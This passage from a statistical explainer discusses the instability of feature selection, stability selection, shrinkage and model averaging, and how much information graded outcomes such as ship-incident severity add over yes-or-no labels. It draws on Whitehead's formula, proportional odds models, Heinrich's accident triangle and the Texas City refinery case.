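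Kim also found that classifiers trained on different groups of 100 patients made the same prediction for 83% of new patients, and with groups of 500 they did so for 97%. The predictions were fairly stable even though the gene lists were not, for the same reason that Ein-Dor and colleagues found seven substitute sets. But classifiers can agree and still be wrong, and even the best ones were wrong about 35% of the time in a test where guessing would be wrong half the time.

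### Putting a number on stability

Overlap is hard to compare between studies, because long lists overlap by chance. Two random choices of eight features out of ten always share at least six. Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 published measures of selection stability and found that none had all five properties they considered essential, among them a constant expected value for random selection. They proposed a new one:

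$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

Here $d$ is the number of candidates, $M$ the number of bootstrap samples, $\hat p_f$ the share of samples in which the method selects feature $f$, and $\bar k$ the average number of features selected. The term $s_f^2$ is zero for a feature selected in every sample or in none, and largest for one selected in half of them. The denominator is the average $s_f^2$ that random selection would give, so identical lists score 1 and random ones about 0. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between doctors, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

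In the invented example with ten real and 40 useless features, stability across fresh samples rises from 0.09 with 20 events to 0.32 with 50, 0.61 with 100 and 0.78 with 200.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 15 selection methods on 71 real data sets, with 25 bootstrap samples for each. Simple filters that score each feature separately were among the most stable, while methods that search step by step through sets of features ranked near the bottom on both stability and prediction. The lasso, the elastic net and tree-based importance predicted best. Filters are stable partly because they give two nearly identical features nearly identical scores and so tend to keep both instead of choosing between them. The drawback is that the selected list then contains duplicates.

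A stable list of features can also be wrong. With enough data, the lasso in the example of age, neglect and deficiencies would select the irrelevant feature every time and get a perfect stability score of 1. Simulated data can test for this error because the informative features are known. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) proposes a new importance score for random forests and tests it on such data, with ten informative features among 50. With equal classes, the new score recovered all ten, and with 20 non-events per event it recovered 9.4. An alternative called net gain fell from 9.6 to 7.8. These drops could come from the imbalance or from the shortage of events, because a higher ratio in the same number of records also means fewer events. At the most extreme ratio, importance based on strictly proper scores such as the Brier score found fewer informative features but gave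 better classifications.

### Selecting only what keeps coming back

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced, uses this instability to decide which features to keep. The analyst draws a random half of the records, runs a selection method such as the lasso on it, and repeats this about 100 times. The analyst then keeps the features that the method selected in at least a chosen share of the halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a share between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results vary little within that range.

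They also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections $V$:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{d}$$

where $\pi$ is the required share and $q$ the average number of features selected per half. With 4,088 candidates, 50 selections per half and a required share of 0.9, at most 0.76 false features should get through on average. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are interchangeable, so that the method has no tendency to prefer one to another, and that it does at least as well as random guessing. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) develops a variant that splits the records into two complementary halves each time. Its limit needs no assumptions about the selection method, but counts only the features that the method selects no more often than chance would.

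In a test on 115 samples of a bacterium, Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six of 4,088 genes, so that only those six could predict the output of vitamin B2. An ordinary lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection picked were all unshuffled. When they also varied the lasso's penalty at random from feature to feature, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one. Under some conditions, random penalties can also stop the lasso from persistently choosing a feature that is merely correlated with a true predictor.

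The method suits problems with thousands of candidates better than it suits the typical rare-event study. With ten candidates, five selections per half and a required share of 0.6, the limit on false selections is 12.5, which is more than the number of candidates. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which includes the paired version in software for genetic sequences, warns users about this. It also reports how often *any* member of a group of related features gets selected, which is a sensible way to handle features that replace one another.

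Stability selection runs the filter on random halves of the data, and each half has only half the events. If the simple filter keeps its 1.96 threshold and a feature must pass in 60% of the halves, this is roughly equivalent, under the normal approximation, to using a threshold of about 3.0 on the full data. A useless feature then passes in only 0.25% of samples. But a real feature with an expected statistic of 1.33 passes in about 5%, so with 20 events the list would usually be empty. An empty list may well be the right answer, but stability selection can't recover information that 20 events don't contain.

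Counting selections across full-sized bootstrap samples is a much weaker safeguard. In a companion study on heart-attack patients, Austin and Tu kept the features that automated selection chose in at least 60% of bootstrap samples, and the resulting small model predicted deaths very well. For a single independent feature, the 60% rule only raises the z-statistic threshold from 1.96 to about 2.2. A 50% rule leaves it unchanged, because a feature exactly on the threshold in the original data passes in half of the bootstrap samples.

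*Beyond binary*, a clinical study of oral cancer, applied the 50% rule to eight candidate features with only 11 events, after a cross-validated lasso had removed all eight. Across 500 bootstrap samples, the lasso selected three features 64.8%, 55.0% and 53.2% of the time, and the study treated them as stable. Only one of the three would pass a 60% rule. The original lasso result, that 11 events were too few to support selecting any feature, was more reliable.

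### Choosing in advance, or not choosing

An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the features from earlier research before looking at the outcomes. The list then stays the same from sample to sample, and no feature is included only because chance exaggerated its effect in the current data. But the earlier research may have missed a useful feature, or its own lists may have come from small samples and automated selection.

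Another option is to keep every candidate and shrink the coefficients, as ridge regression does. The example of ten real and 40 useless features shows when this beats selection. The table gives the expected squared error of all 50 coefficients together, as a multiple of the error from using no features at all, assuming independent features with normally distributed estimates:

| Treatment of the 50 candidates | 20 events | 200 events |
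|---|---|---|
| Use none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep all without shrinking | 2.81 | 0.28 |
| Keep those that pass 1.96 | 1.63 | 0.13 |
| Keep all and shrink by the best common factor | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Use the ten real ones, known in advance | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Prior knowledge helps most with both 20 and 200 events. Among the methods that don't use it, only shrinkage does better than ignoring all the features when there are 20 events, and selecting features by significance does worse. With 200 events, selection does best of these methods because it removes most of the useless features and keeps almost all of the real ones. In real analyses, nobody knows the best shrinkage factor in advance, and an ordinary logistic regression with 50 features and 20 events would probably fail through separation.

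Model averaging lies between selecting and shrinking. It fits many models with different sets of features and weights each by how well the data support it, so a doubtful feature gets a small weight instead of being simply kept or dropped. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (2025), a preregistered comparison of 28 methods on simulated outcomes, found that a Bayesian version was the most robust, with or without separation. The lasso and two similar penalties were strong alternatives when separation was likely and the user did not need a measure of uncertainty about the model. In every simulation, the true model was among those considered, which a real study can't count on.

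### Selected features need not be causes

A selection method can keep a feature that predicts the event, whether or not the feature causes it. If inspection deficiencies are a proxy for neglect, the method may keep the deficiencies and drop neglect. An inspector can still use the deficiencies to identify dangerous ships. But a manager who fixes only the listed deficiencies and continues to neglect everything else may lower the predicted risk without making the ship much safer.

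A feature that isn't selected may still matter. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that their seven substitute sets included several genes with known roles in cancer, none of which was in the top 70. They concluded that researchers looking for treatment targets should search the much longer list of genes related to survival. In the ship records, a feature's absence from a list based on 534 events would likewise be weak evidence that it has no effect.

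## How much information does a graded outcome add?

For Chen and colleagues' ship records, a three-level grade carries about ten times as much information as a severe-event label and almost exactly as much as an any-event label. The gain comes from counting minor incidents, and ranking them below severe ones adds almost nothing. The short calculation that shows this requires a model for graded outcomes.

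### One scale, several cut-offs

The standard choice is the proportional odds model. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models*, a web guide, traces it to a 1967 paper by Walker and Duncan, and its usual name comes from a 1980 paper by Peter McCullagh. For an outcome $Y$ with levels 1 to $K$, it sets

$$\log\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = \alpha_k + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_mx_m$$

at each cut-off $k$ from 1 to $K-1$. Every cut-off has its own constant $\alpha_k$, but the coefficients are the same at all of them. With two levels there is only one cut-off, and the model is ordinary logistic regression.

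Suppose a typical ship has a 4.4% chance of any incident and a 0.41% chance of reaching the high level, the overall frequencies in Chen and colleagues' data. Suppose also that poor maintenance doubles the odds of any incident. Under proportional odds, it also doubles the odds of reaching the high level, so a poorly maintained ship's chances are 8.4% and 0.81%.

Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, describe a picture that leads to the same model. Each unit has a hidden severity

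$$U = \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_mx_m + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. Nobody observes $U$ itself, only which cut-points it has passed. For the typical ship, with its weighted sum of features set to zero, the cut-points are 3.08 for any incident and 5.50 for the high level. Doubling the odds moves the ship's whole distribution up by log 2, or 0.69, while the cut-points stay where they are.

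On this view, minor and severe incidents both provide information about the same hidden quantity, $U$, which is higher for severe incidents. A year without incidents shows only that $U$ stayed below 3.08, and 95.6% of the records fall into that single category.

### Whitehead's formula

Information, in the statistical sense, is one divided by the squared standard error of a coefficient. Doubling the information has the same effect on precision as doubling the number of records. Whitehead's 1993 paper on sample sizes for ordered outcomes gives a formula for two groups of equal size, such as old and newer ships. It assumes a small effect that is the same at every cut-off. If $N$ is the total number of records and $p_j$ the share of them at level $j$, then

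$$\text{information} \approx \frac{N}{12}\left(1 - \sum_j p_j^3\right)$$

The part in brackets is the information per record on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the information from a continuous outcome without ties. It is also the chance that three records drawn at random are not all at the same level.

For two levels with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the bracket becomes

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

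This is three times the $\pi(1-\pi)$ that each record contributes in King and Zeng's formula for logistic regression. For the invented fleet of 1,000 ships with 20 incidents, the formula gives a standard error of 0.45 for the log odds ratio. The exact calculation gave 0.47, which is close even though an odds ratio of 1.88 is not especially small.

University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through an example from Whitehead's paper. A doctor rates each patient's condition at the end of a trial as very good, good, moderate or poor. In the control group, the shares are 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The researchers hope the treatment will raise the share rated good or better from 70% to 85%, an odds ratio of 2.43. With the shares averaged over both groups, the bracket is 0.857, and the trial needs 187 patients for a 90% chance of detecting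 the effect.

If the researchers recorded only whether each patient's outcome was good or better, the bracketed term would fall to 0.523 and they would need about 306 patients. If they recorded only whether the outcome was poor, as it would be for 7% of patients on average, the term would fall to 0.200 and they would need about 800.

### What the formula gives for the ships

The same formula gives these values for the three ways to label the 131,652 ship records. The standard errors are for a feature that splits the records in half:

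| Label | Shares of records | Information per record | Standard error of log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-event (high level only) | 99.59%, 0.41% | 0.0121 | 0.087 |
| Any-event | 95.62%, 4.38% | 0.12551 | 0.027 |
| Three-level grade | 95.62%, 3.97%, 0.41% | 0.12553 | 0.027 |

The any-event label carries 10.4 times as much information as the severe-event label, which is nearly the ratio of their event counts. Replacing the any-event label with the grade adds 0.017% to the information, about as much as one more incident would add to the 5,760. The records overlap, so all three standard errors are too small.

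If three records are drawn at random, splitting the incidents into medium and high can matter only when all three have an incident, because otherwise the any-event label already distinguishes them. All three have an incident in about one draw in 12,000, so the gain is tiny.

Splitting a level into two parts with shares $a$ and $b$ adds $3ab(a+b)$ to the information per record. When the level is rare, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ are all small, so their product is very small. Even if Chen and colleagues had divided their incident records into a hundred levels instead of two, the total could not have exceeded $1 - 0.9562^3$, or 0.1256. The any-event label already reaches 99.9% of that limit. The limit depends only on the share of records in the lowest level, and that share is the same for the any-event label and for any grade whose lowest level is "nothing happened".

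The weights of individual records lead to the same conclusion. When effects are small, a record's influence on each coefficient is proportional to its weight, which is the share of records below its level minus the share above it. Under the any-event label, every incident record has a weight of 0.956. Under the grade, medium records have a weight of 0.952 and high records 0.996. A high record therefore counts only about 5% more than a medium one, so choosing a graded label does little to make the model give more weight to disasters.

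This bears on Chen and colleagues' worry about feature selection. If a feature affects the odds equally at both cut-offs, its test statistic will typically differ by about 0.01 between the grade and the any-event label, so only a feature very close to the threshold could be selected under one label and dropped under the other. A larger change in the list of selected features would suggest that some features affect minor and severe incidents differently. That would be a reason to be careful about which question is being asked, not evidence that the grade contains more information.

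Splitting the *bottom* level would add much more. Suppose companies reliably recorded near misses, and 10% of all the ship records had a near miss but no incident. The information per record would be 0.371 with a four-level grade, almost three times as much as with the three-level one. The extra information would come from the near misses, and an occurrence label that counted them as events would provide nearly as much as the four-level grade, at 0.369 per record. These figures assume that the same features lead to near misses and incidents, and that careful companies are no more likely than others to report their near misses.

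### Outcomes that fill several levels

Grading adds much more information when the outcome is spread over several levels with many cases in each. Harrell's *popower function* documents a program that uses Whitehead's method to calculate a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If 20% of the control group have the event, a trial with 347 patients in each group has about a 91% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.5. The table shows the odds ratio that the same trial could detect, with the same chance, if the outcome had other levels. Odds ratios closer to 1 are smaller effects, so higher numbers are better.

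| Shares in the control group | Information per patient | Detectable odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.486 | 0.501 |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.650 | 0.562 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.750 | 0.603 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.844 | 0.615 |
| Three equal levels | 0.889 | 0.629 |
| Five equal levels | 0.960 | 0.641 |
| Continuous, no ties | 1.000 | 0.647 |

(The information column uses the control group's shares. The program averages over both groups, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

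Splitting the 20% with the event into two levels improves the detectable odds ratio only from 0.500 to 0.501. A yes-or-no outcome that divides the patients evenly does much better, at 0.603. How evenly the patients are spread across the levels matters most. Five equal levels come within 4% of the information in a continuous outcome, so there is little reason to build very fine scales. If one level holds 70% of the patients, the information per patient cannot exceed 0.657, however finely the rest are divided.

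In *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome*, Ceyisakar, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) tested how much grading outcomes helps to identify hospitals with unusually good or bad results, a task closer to the ship problem than a drug trial is. Health authorities often compare hospitals by death rates, but deaths are few, so chance can easily hide the differences. The researchers drew patients from two real data sets, one of 9,578 people with traumatic brain injury and one of 1,657 with acute stroke, and assigned them to 250 fictitious hospitals. They gave each hospital its own effect on patients' outcomes, then counted how many hospitals each analysis correctly flagged as different from the average. They repeated the simulation 500 times, with 25 to 200 patients per hospital.

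The brain-injury outcome scale had four levels and the stroke scale had six. Patients were well spread across the levels of both scales. Among brain-injury patients, 48% had an unfavourable outcome, and 32% died or remained in a vegetative state. Among stroke patients, 44% had an unfavourable outcome, and 21% died or were severely disabled.

| Condition | Patients saved by grading, against "unfavourable outcome" | Against the label for the worst level |
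|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | up to 13% | up to 37% |
| Stroke | up to 32% | up to 63% |

In one of the stroke comparisons, the graded analysis needed 73 patients per hospital to flag a given share of hospitals, compared with 134 for the unfavourable outcome label and 200 for the worst level label. False alarms did not increase, as all the analyses wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of hospitals when the hospitals did not differ.

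The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The abstract swaps the conditions for the 13% and the 32%, and going from 134 patients to 73 is a saving of 46%, above the stated maximum of 32%. Whitehead's formula also limits the possible savings, because no scale can provide more than 1 unit of information per patient. For stroke, the limits are 26% against the unfavourable-outcome label and 50% against the worst-level label, and the simulation exceeded both. This is probably partly because Ceyisakar and colleagues generated outcomes from a model that does not impose proportional odds, so a hospital's effect could differ between levels. They also adjusted for patients' age and condition on arrival, which the formula leaves out.

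Even by the formula, the stroke scale should provide nearly twice as much information as its worst-level label. The ship grade provides ten times as much as the severe-event label, but only as much as the label for any incident. The stroke scale provides more than any yes-or-no label because its outcomes are spread across six levels, which no single cut-off can capture.

### Throwing away a measurement

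Many yes-or-no outcomes start out as numbers. Researchers measure blood pressure or weight, choose a cut-off, and record only which side of it each patient falls on. This is called dichotomising. If the measurement has a normal distribution and a treatment shifts its average slightly, splitting at the median keeps 64% of the information about that shift. A cut-off that counts 10% of patients as events keeps 34%, and one that counts 1% keeps only 7%. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) shows the same pattern in models that map disease prevalence, with the greatest loss where prevalence is close to 0% or 100%.

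In a 2026 paper, Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell examined 21,435 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Of these, 14,211 (66%) had a binary outcome and 7,224 (34%) a numerical one. The trials with binary outcomes were larger on average, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Van Zwet reports in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* that they concluded researchers enlarge their trials to make up for binary outcomes, but not by enough.

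This compares different trials, not two analyses of the same trials, so other differences between the trials may contribute. Some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with, so there is no finer measurement to recover. The paper's estimate of the loss from dichotomising also depends on the assumption that some transformation, such as a logarithm, would make the original measurements roughly normal.

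An authority that must decide whether to inspect a ship can still train its model on a finer outcome than yes or no, if one exists. Doctors often defend dichotomising by saying that they have to make yes-or-no decisions. One commenter on van Zwet's post replies that a track coach either picks a runner for the Olympics or doesn't, but that no coach would want a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow".

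The large losses from dichotomising blood pressure are a poor guide to how much information a yes-or-no label loses for ship incidents. Another reader asked about outcomes such as seizures and migraines, where many patients have none. Van Zwet had not studied these, but suspected that one process might determine whether a patient has any seizures and another how many, in which case it can make sense to analyse them separately. Incident severity is an extreme case of this kind, with zeros in 95.6% of the records.

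### From comparing treatments to predicting risks

Most evidence for graded outcomes comes from trials, which estimate one coefficient, the effect of the treatment. A predicted risk depends on the coefficients of all the features and the constant for the chosen cut-off. Data on minor incidents can make the coefficient estimates more precise, but the precision of the constant for the high level depends on how many records reach that level. With 534 such records, the constant's standard error is about 0.043 whichever label the analyst uses.

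The benefit for prediction therefore depends on how many features the model has. Suppose that proportional odds holds exactly and that the features are independent, have small effects and each split the ship records in half. The typical error in a ship's predicted odds of reaching the high level is then:

| Features in the model | Trained on the severe-event label | Trained on the three-level grade |
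|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 30 | 24% | 9% |

With one feature, ten times the information about its coefficient reduces the error by only a quarter, because most of the remaining error comes from the constant. With 30 features, most of the error comes from the coefficients, and using the grade cuts the total error by almost two thirds. Training a logistic regression on the any-event label, then keeping its coefficients and refitting only the constant on the 534 high records, gives the same errors as using the grade, to the digits shown.

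Faletto and Bien prove that, however rare the event, the proportional odds model can estimate the coefficients precisely as long as two adjacent levels are reasonably common. The proof assumes that the coefficients are the same at every cut-off. If they differ a lot, according to *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models*, the model can still identify the better of two treatments, but its predicted probabilities will be wrong for at least one level. Such errors are a bigger problem in a forecast of shipwrecks than in a trial, because the most important level has the fewest records for detecting them.

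## When can minor events teach a model about severe ones?

Minor incidents make a ship model more precise about severe ones only if the two are related. The argument for using them has three premises:

- Minor and severe events have causes in common.
- Each feature multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cut-off, which is the proportional odds assumption.
- The records include minor events reliably, or at least miss them evenly.

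Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, age might raise the odds of both scrapes and sinkings, but raise the odds of sinking far more.

### Do minor and severe accidents share causes?

Safety managers have long argued about whether minor accidents can teach us about severe ones. H. W. Heinrich, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* was first published in 1931, estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a major one. Many safety managers concluded from these ratios, usually drawn as a triangle, that preventing the frequent small accidents would reduce the rare severe ones in proportion.

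Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compares the four editions of Heinrich's book. In the first, a chart states that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". The second edition instead calls the accidents similar and "of the same kind", and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich reported no new data to explain the changes. The fourth edition puts the size of the original study at over 5,000 cases, a figure the earlier editions do not give. Manuele could not find the underlying research and doubts that it existed. At Heinrich's ratios, the study would have needed files on more than 4,500 no-injury accidents, and companies rarely keep such files.

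Whatever its source, the triangle reveals little about causes. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) lists assumptions made by people who use the triangle, including that injuries of differing severity have the same underlying causes and that all minor injuries have the same potential to be serious. The ratios support neither assumption, because a triangle appears whenever severe outcomes are rarer than minor ones, even if their causes differ. For example, a company would have a triangle if paper cuts were common in its offices and explosions occasionally happened in its plant.

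Checking whether severe injuries fall when minor ones do is more informative. Manuele cites American insurance figures for 1999 and 2003, between which workplace injury claims became less frequent. Claims worth \$10,000 to \$50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under \$2,000, and claims above \$50,000 fell about a fifth as much. If all injuries had the same causes, the declines should have been similar, but some of the gap could be due to workers becoming less likely to file small claims.

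In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of data on the recordable injury rate, which counts injuries that need more than first aid, and found no discernible association with deaths. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. This makes the first result weaker evidence that minor injuries and deaths have different causes, because a rate that is mostly noise would show little association with deaths even if the causes were the same.

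Severe injuries may differ from minor ones in the type of hazard that causes them. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, define a high-energy hazard as one involving more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an 80-kilogram person falling two metres. Among 31 utility and construction organizations, those that controlled a larger share of their high-energy hazards had lower long-run rates of serious injury and death. But organizations with low overall injury rates in the past also tended to control high-energy hazards better later. The overall injury rate therefore gave some information about severe risk, perhaps because well-run organizations are better at preventing both minor and severe injuries.

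Data on cuts may help a model forecast explosions if the same features are associated with both. But a manager can prevent explosions by preventing cuts only if the two share causes that the manager can change.

The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 is the standard warning against relying on minor injuries to predict severe accidents. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery reported its "best ever" recordable injury rate to a senior executive in July 2004, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

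But losses of containment, such as leaks, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died at the site in 2004. An internal presentation that August attributed over 90% of BP's refinery losses from process accidents that year to Texas City. According to a BP vice-president, executives considered intervening further but did not, because personal injury rates had improved.

Slips and cuts depend on things like footwear and gloves, whereas explosions depend on the state of pipes and instruments. Leaks are also minor events, and they were increasing. The case therefore suggests that minor events are still worth using when they are small versions of the severe one. But it covers a single site, which investigators studied because it exploded, so it can't show how often low injury rates precede disasters.

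Chen and colleagues argue the opposite, also from an anecdote. The ship that hit a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 had collided with a wall in the port of Antwerp in 2016, and inspectors in Chile had found a propulsion deficiency in 2023. Nobody has counted how many ships with similar histories have had no collision since.

The mildest incidents, Category C, cause no significant damage and leave the ship seaworthy. A small engine-room fire and a bump against a quay both fit that description. The fire is probably informative about fires that destroy ships, and the bump much less so, but each adds one point to the ship's total severity. An analyst could grade each kind of incident separately, but would then have fewer records for each.

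### Which incidents reach the records?

Under-reporting does limited harm if it affects all ships equally. If companies failed to report a random half of their minor incidents, the odds of a reported minor incident would roughly halve for every ship. This would lower the model's constant term but hardly change the other coefficients, although the estimates would become less precise.

Uneven reporting can reverse a conclusion. Take two invented companies, each with 10,000 ship records. The careless company has twice as many minor incidents as the careful one and four times as many severe ones:

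| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 400 | 800 |
| Share of minor incidents reported | 90% | 30% |
| Minor incidents reported | 360 | 240 |
| Severe incidents, all reported | 20 | 80 |
| Records with any reported incident | 380 | 320 |

With an any-event label, the careless company's odds of a reported incident are 0.84 times the careful company's, so the careless company's ships look safer. A proportional odds model on the three levels gives almost the same ratio, because 600 of the 700 reported incidents are minor. It would put the risk of a severe incident at 0.54% for the careful company and 0.46% for the careless one, but the true risks are 0.2% and 0.8%. A severe-event label ranks the two companies correctly, even with only 100 events.

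Reporting habits can affect the features as well. A company that reports every incident builds up a long record and will probably keep reporting them all. Past incidents would then help a model predict future ones, partly because both counts depend on the same habit. Testing the model on new any-event records would not reveal this problem, since those labels have the same bias, but testing it on severe events would be more likely to reveal it, because events such as sinkings are hard to leave unreported.

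We don't know how large the bias in the ship data is, but companies have motives to under-report. Bayona and colleagues note that injury counts are prone to under-reporting, especially when incentive programmes depend on them. At Texas City, where safety scores affected bonuses, the 2005 business plan listed among its key risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The refinery's low injury rate may therefore be partly due to unreported injuries. Knapp and Van de Velden dropped less serious ship incidents because of under-reporting. In Chen and colleagues' data, under-reporting can affect even the high level, because three reported Category C incidents in a year are enough to reach it.

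### What does a model gain if the premises hold?

Faletto and Bien prove three theorems about this, all for large samples. The first concerns logistic regression trained on the rare event alone. If no unit's risk exceeds $\pi_{\text{rare}}$, the average squared relative error of a predicted risk is at least about

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_{\text{rare}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

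where $n$ is the number of records and $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the size and correlation of the features. In a model with no features, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1 and the bound is about one divided by the number of events. As King and Zeng's formula also implies, the error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

In the second theorem, the true coefficients are known and only the constant has to be estimated. The predicted risks are then more precise for every unit, except possibly those whose features equal a particular weighted average.

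A proportional odds model can give good coefficients however rare the top level becomes, provided that the two lower levels are both common. The constant for the top cut-off still has to be estimated from the few severe events.

"Common" has a precise meaning here. Every unit's chance of being at each of the two lower levels must lie within some distance $\Delta$ of one half, where $\Delta$ is less than one half. In addition, no unit's chance of reaching the top level may exceed

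$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\Delta\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\Delta\right)$$

A second limit, which depends on the features, may be even lower. Faletto and Bien support this limit with analysis and simulations but do not prove that real data can satisfy it.

The ship data hardly meet these conditions, because 95.6% of the records are at the low level. Suppose the safest ships have a 0.5% chance of ending the year at the medium level. Then $\Delta$ is at least 0.495, and the conditions require every ship's chance of reaching the high level to be at most 0.25%. The fleet's average is 0.41%. A model can still learn about the high level from the medium records when the theorem doesn't apply.

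### A feature that works in opposite directions

Suppose half of a fleet of 100,000 ships sail short coastal routes and the other half cross oceans. Coastal ships enter port more often, so they have more minor bumps, but they are close to shelter and seldom sink. The invented figures below give the whole fleet nearly the same mix of levels as Chen and colleagues' records:

| | Coastal | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
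| Ships | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Minor incident | 3,000 (6%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Severe incident | 100 (0.2%) | 300 (0.6%) |
| Severe risk forecast by proportional odds | 0.57% | 0.23% |

Compared with ocean ships, coastal ships have 2.48 times the odds of any incident but 0.33 times the odds of a severe one. A proportional odds model has to use a single factor for both, and the maximum likelihood estimate is 2.46 because minor incidents outnumber severe ones ten to one. The model therefore predicts 284 severe incidents among coastal ships and 116 among ocean ships, when the actual counts were 100 and 300.

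The total of 400 is right, so checking the average forecast would not reveal a problem. The model's AUC for any incident is 0.61, which is respectable for one yes-or-no feature. Its AUC for severe incidents is 0.37, worse than random, so an authority that used it to prevent shipwrecks would inspect the wrong ships. Most violations of proportional odds are milder than this, but the error always arises because the forecast for severe events follows the pattern of the minor ones.

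### Separate models for each cut-off

The safest way to avoid such a mistake is to fit a separate model for each cut-off between levels, with no parameters shared between them. Frank and Hall's *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification* does this by turning an outcome with $K$ levels into $K-1$ yes-or-no questions, one per cut-off. For the ships, one model would estimate the probability that a record is above the low level, and another the probability that it is above the medium level. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the probability of the medium level.

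The method works with any algorithm that produces probabilities, but it can't improve predictions of the rarest level. The probability of the high level comes entirely from the second model, which is the same as a model trained on a yes-or-no label for that level. Its training data contain 534 events, and the medium records count only as non-events.

Frank and Hall tested their method with decision trees on 29 data sets, dividing each numerical outcome into three, five or ten levels of equal size. With five levels, the method was significantly more accurate than an ordinary decision tree on 17 data sets and significantly less accurate on one. None of the levels was rare, so these results don't show how well the method predicts rare events such as shipwrecks.

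Because the models are separate, their predictions can contradict each other. If one gives a ship a 1% chance of any incident and the other gives it a 3% chance of a severe one, the implied chance of a medium outcome is −2%. *XGBOrdinal*, by Kahl, Kahl and Jonas, builds the method into XGBoost. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest, which here gives 97.1% for no incident, 0% for medium and 2.9% for severe. It had a lower average error in the predicted level than ordinary XGBoost on all five data sets tested. Kahl, Kahl and Jonas note that the models for the lowest and highest cut-offs face the most imbalanced data, but leave that problem to future work.

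### Borrowing part of the information

Peterson and Harrell's partial proportional odds model (1990) is a compromise between using one set of coefficients for all cut-offs and fitting a separate set at each. It lets chosen features have a different effect at some cut-offs. Harrell's *Borrowing Information Across Outcomes* (2024) applies it to clinical trials in which death is the worst level of a graded outcome. The treatment has an effect $\beta$ on the log-odds at every cut-off and an extra effect $\tau$ on death alone, so its total effect on the log-odds of death is $\beta+\tau$.

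If the data alone determine $\tau$, the estimated effect on death is as imprecise as one from an analysis of deaths only. Harrell therefore adds a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes about $\tau$ before seeing the data. The prior is centred on zero, and its width sets how much the minor events influence the estimated effect on death. A very narrow prior forces proportional odds, while a very wide one makes the model estimate that effect from deaths alone.

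Harrell's example has 800 patients, half of them treated:

| Outcome | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, no ventilator | 300 | 335 |
| Alive, on a ventilator | 70 | 40 |
| Dead | 30 | 25 |

The treatment multiplies the odds of ventilation or death by 0.58 and the odds of death by 0.82. With only 55 deaths, the 95% interval for the death odds ratio runs from about 0.47 to 1.42. Assuming full proportional odds would change the estimate for death to about 0.60, a much larger effect that comes mostly from patients on ventilators. Harrell instead chooses a prior with a 90% chance that the two odds ratios differ by less than a factor of two. With this prior, the estimate for death is 0.78, the probability that the treatment reduces deaths is 0.83, and the probability of an overall benefit is 0.998.

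In a simulated trial with 1,449 patients and six outcome levels, an analysis of deaths alone has a 50% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 0.65. An analysis that also borrows information from the other levels has an 80% chance, using a prior that gives a 90% chance of the odds ratios being within a factor of 2.4 of each other. Some of that gain comes from a looser standard of proof, a 95% probability of benefit instead of a two-sided test at the 5% level. Under the looser standard, the analysis of deaths alone would succeed about 62% of the time. The simulated treatment also had the same effect at every level, so borrowing could not produce a misleading result.

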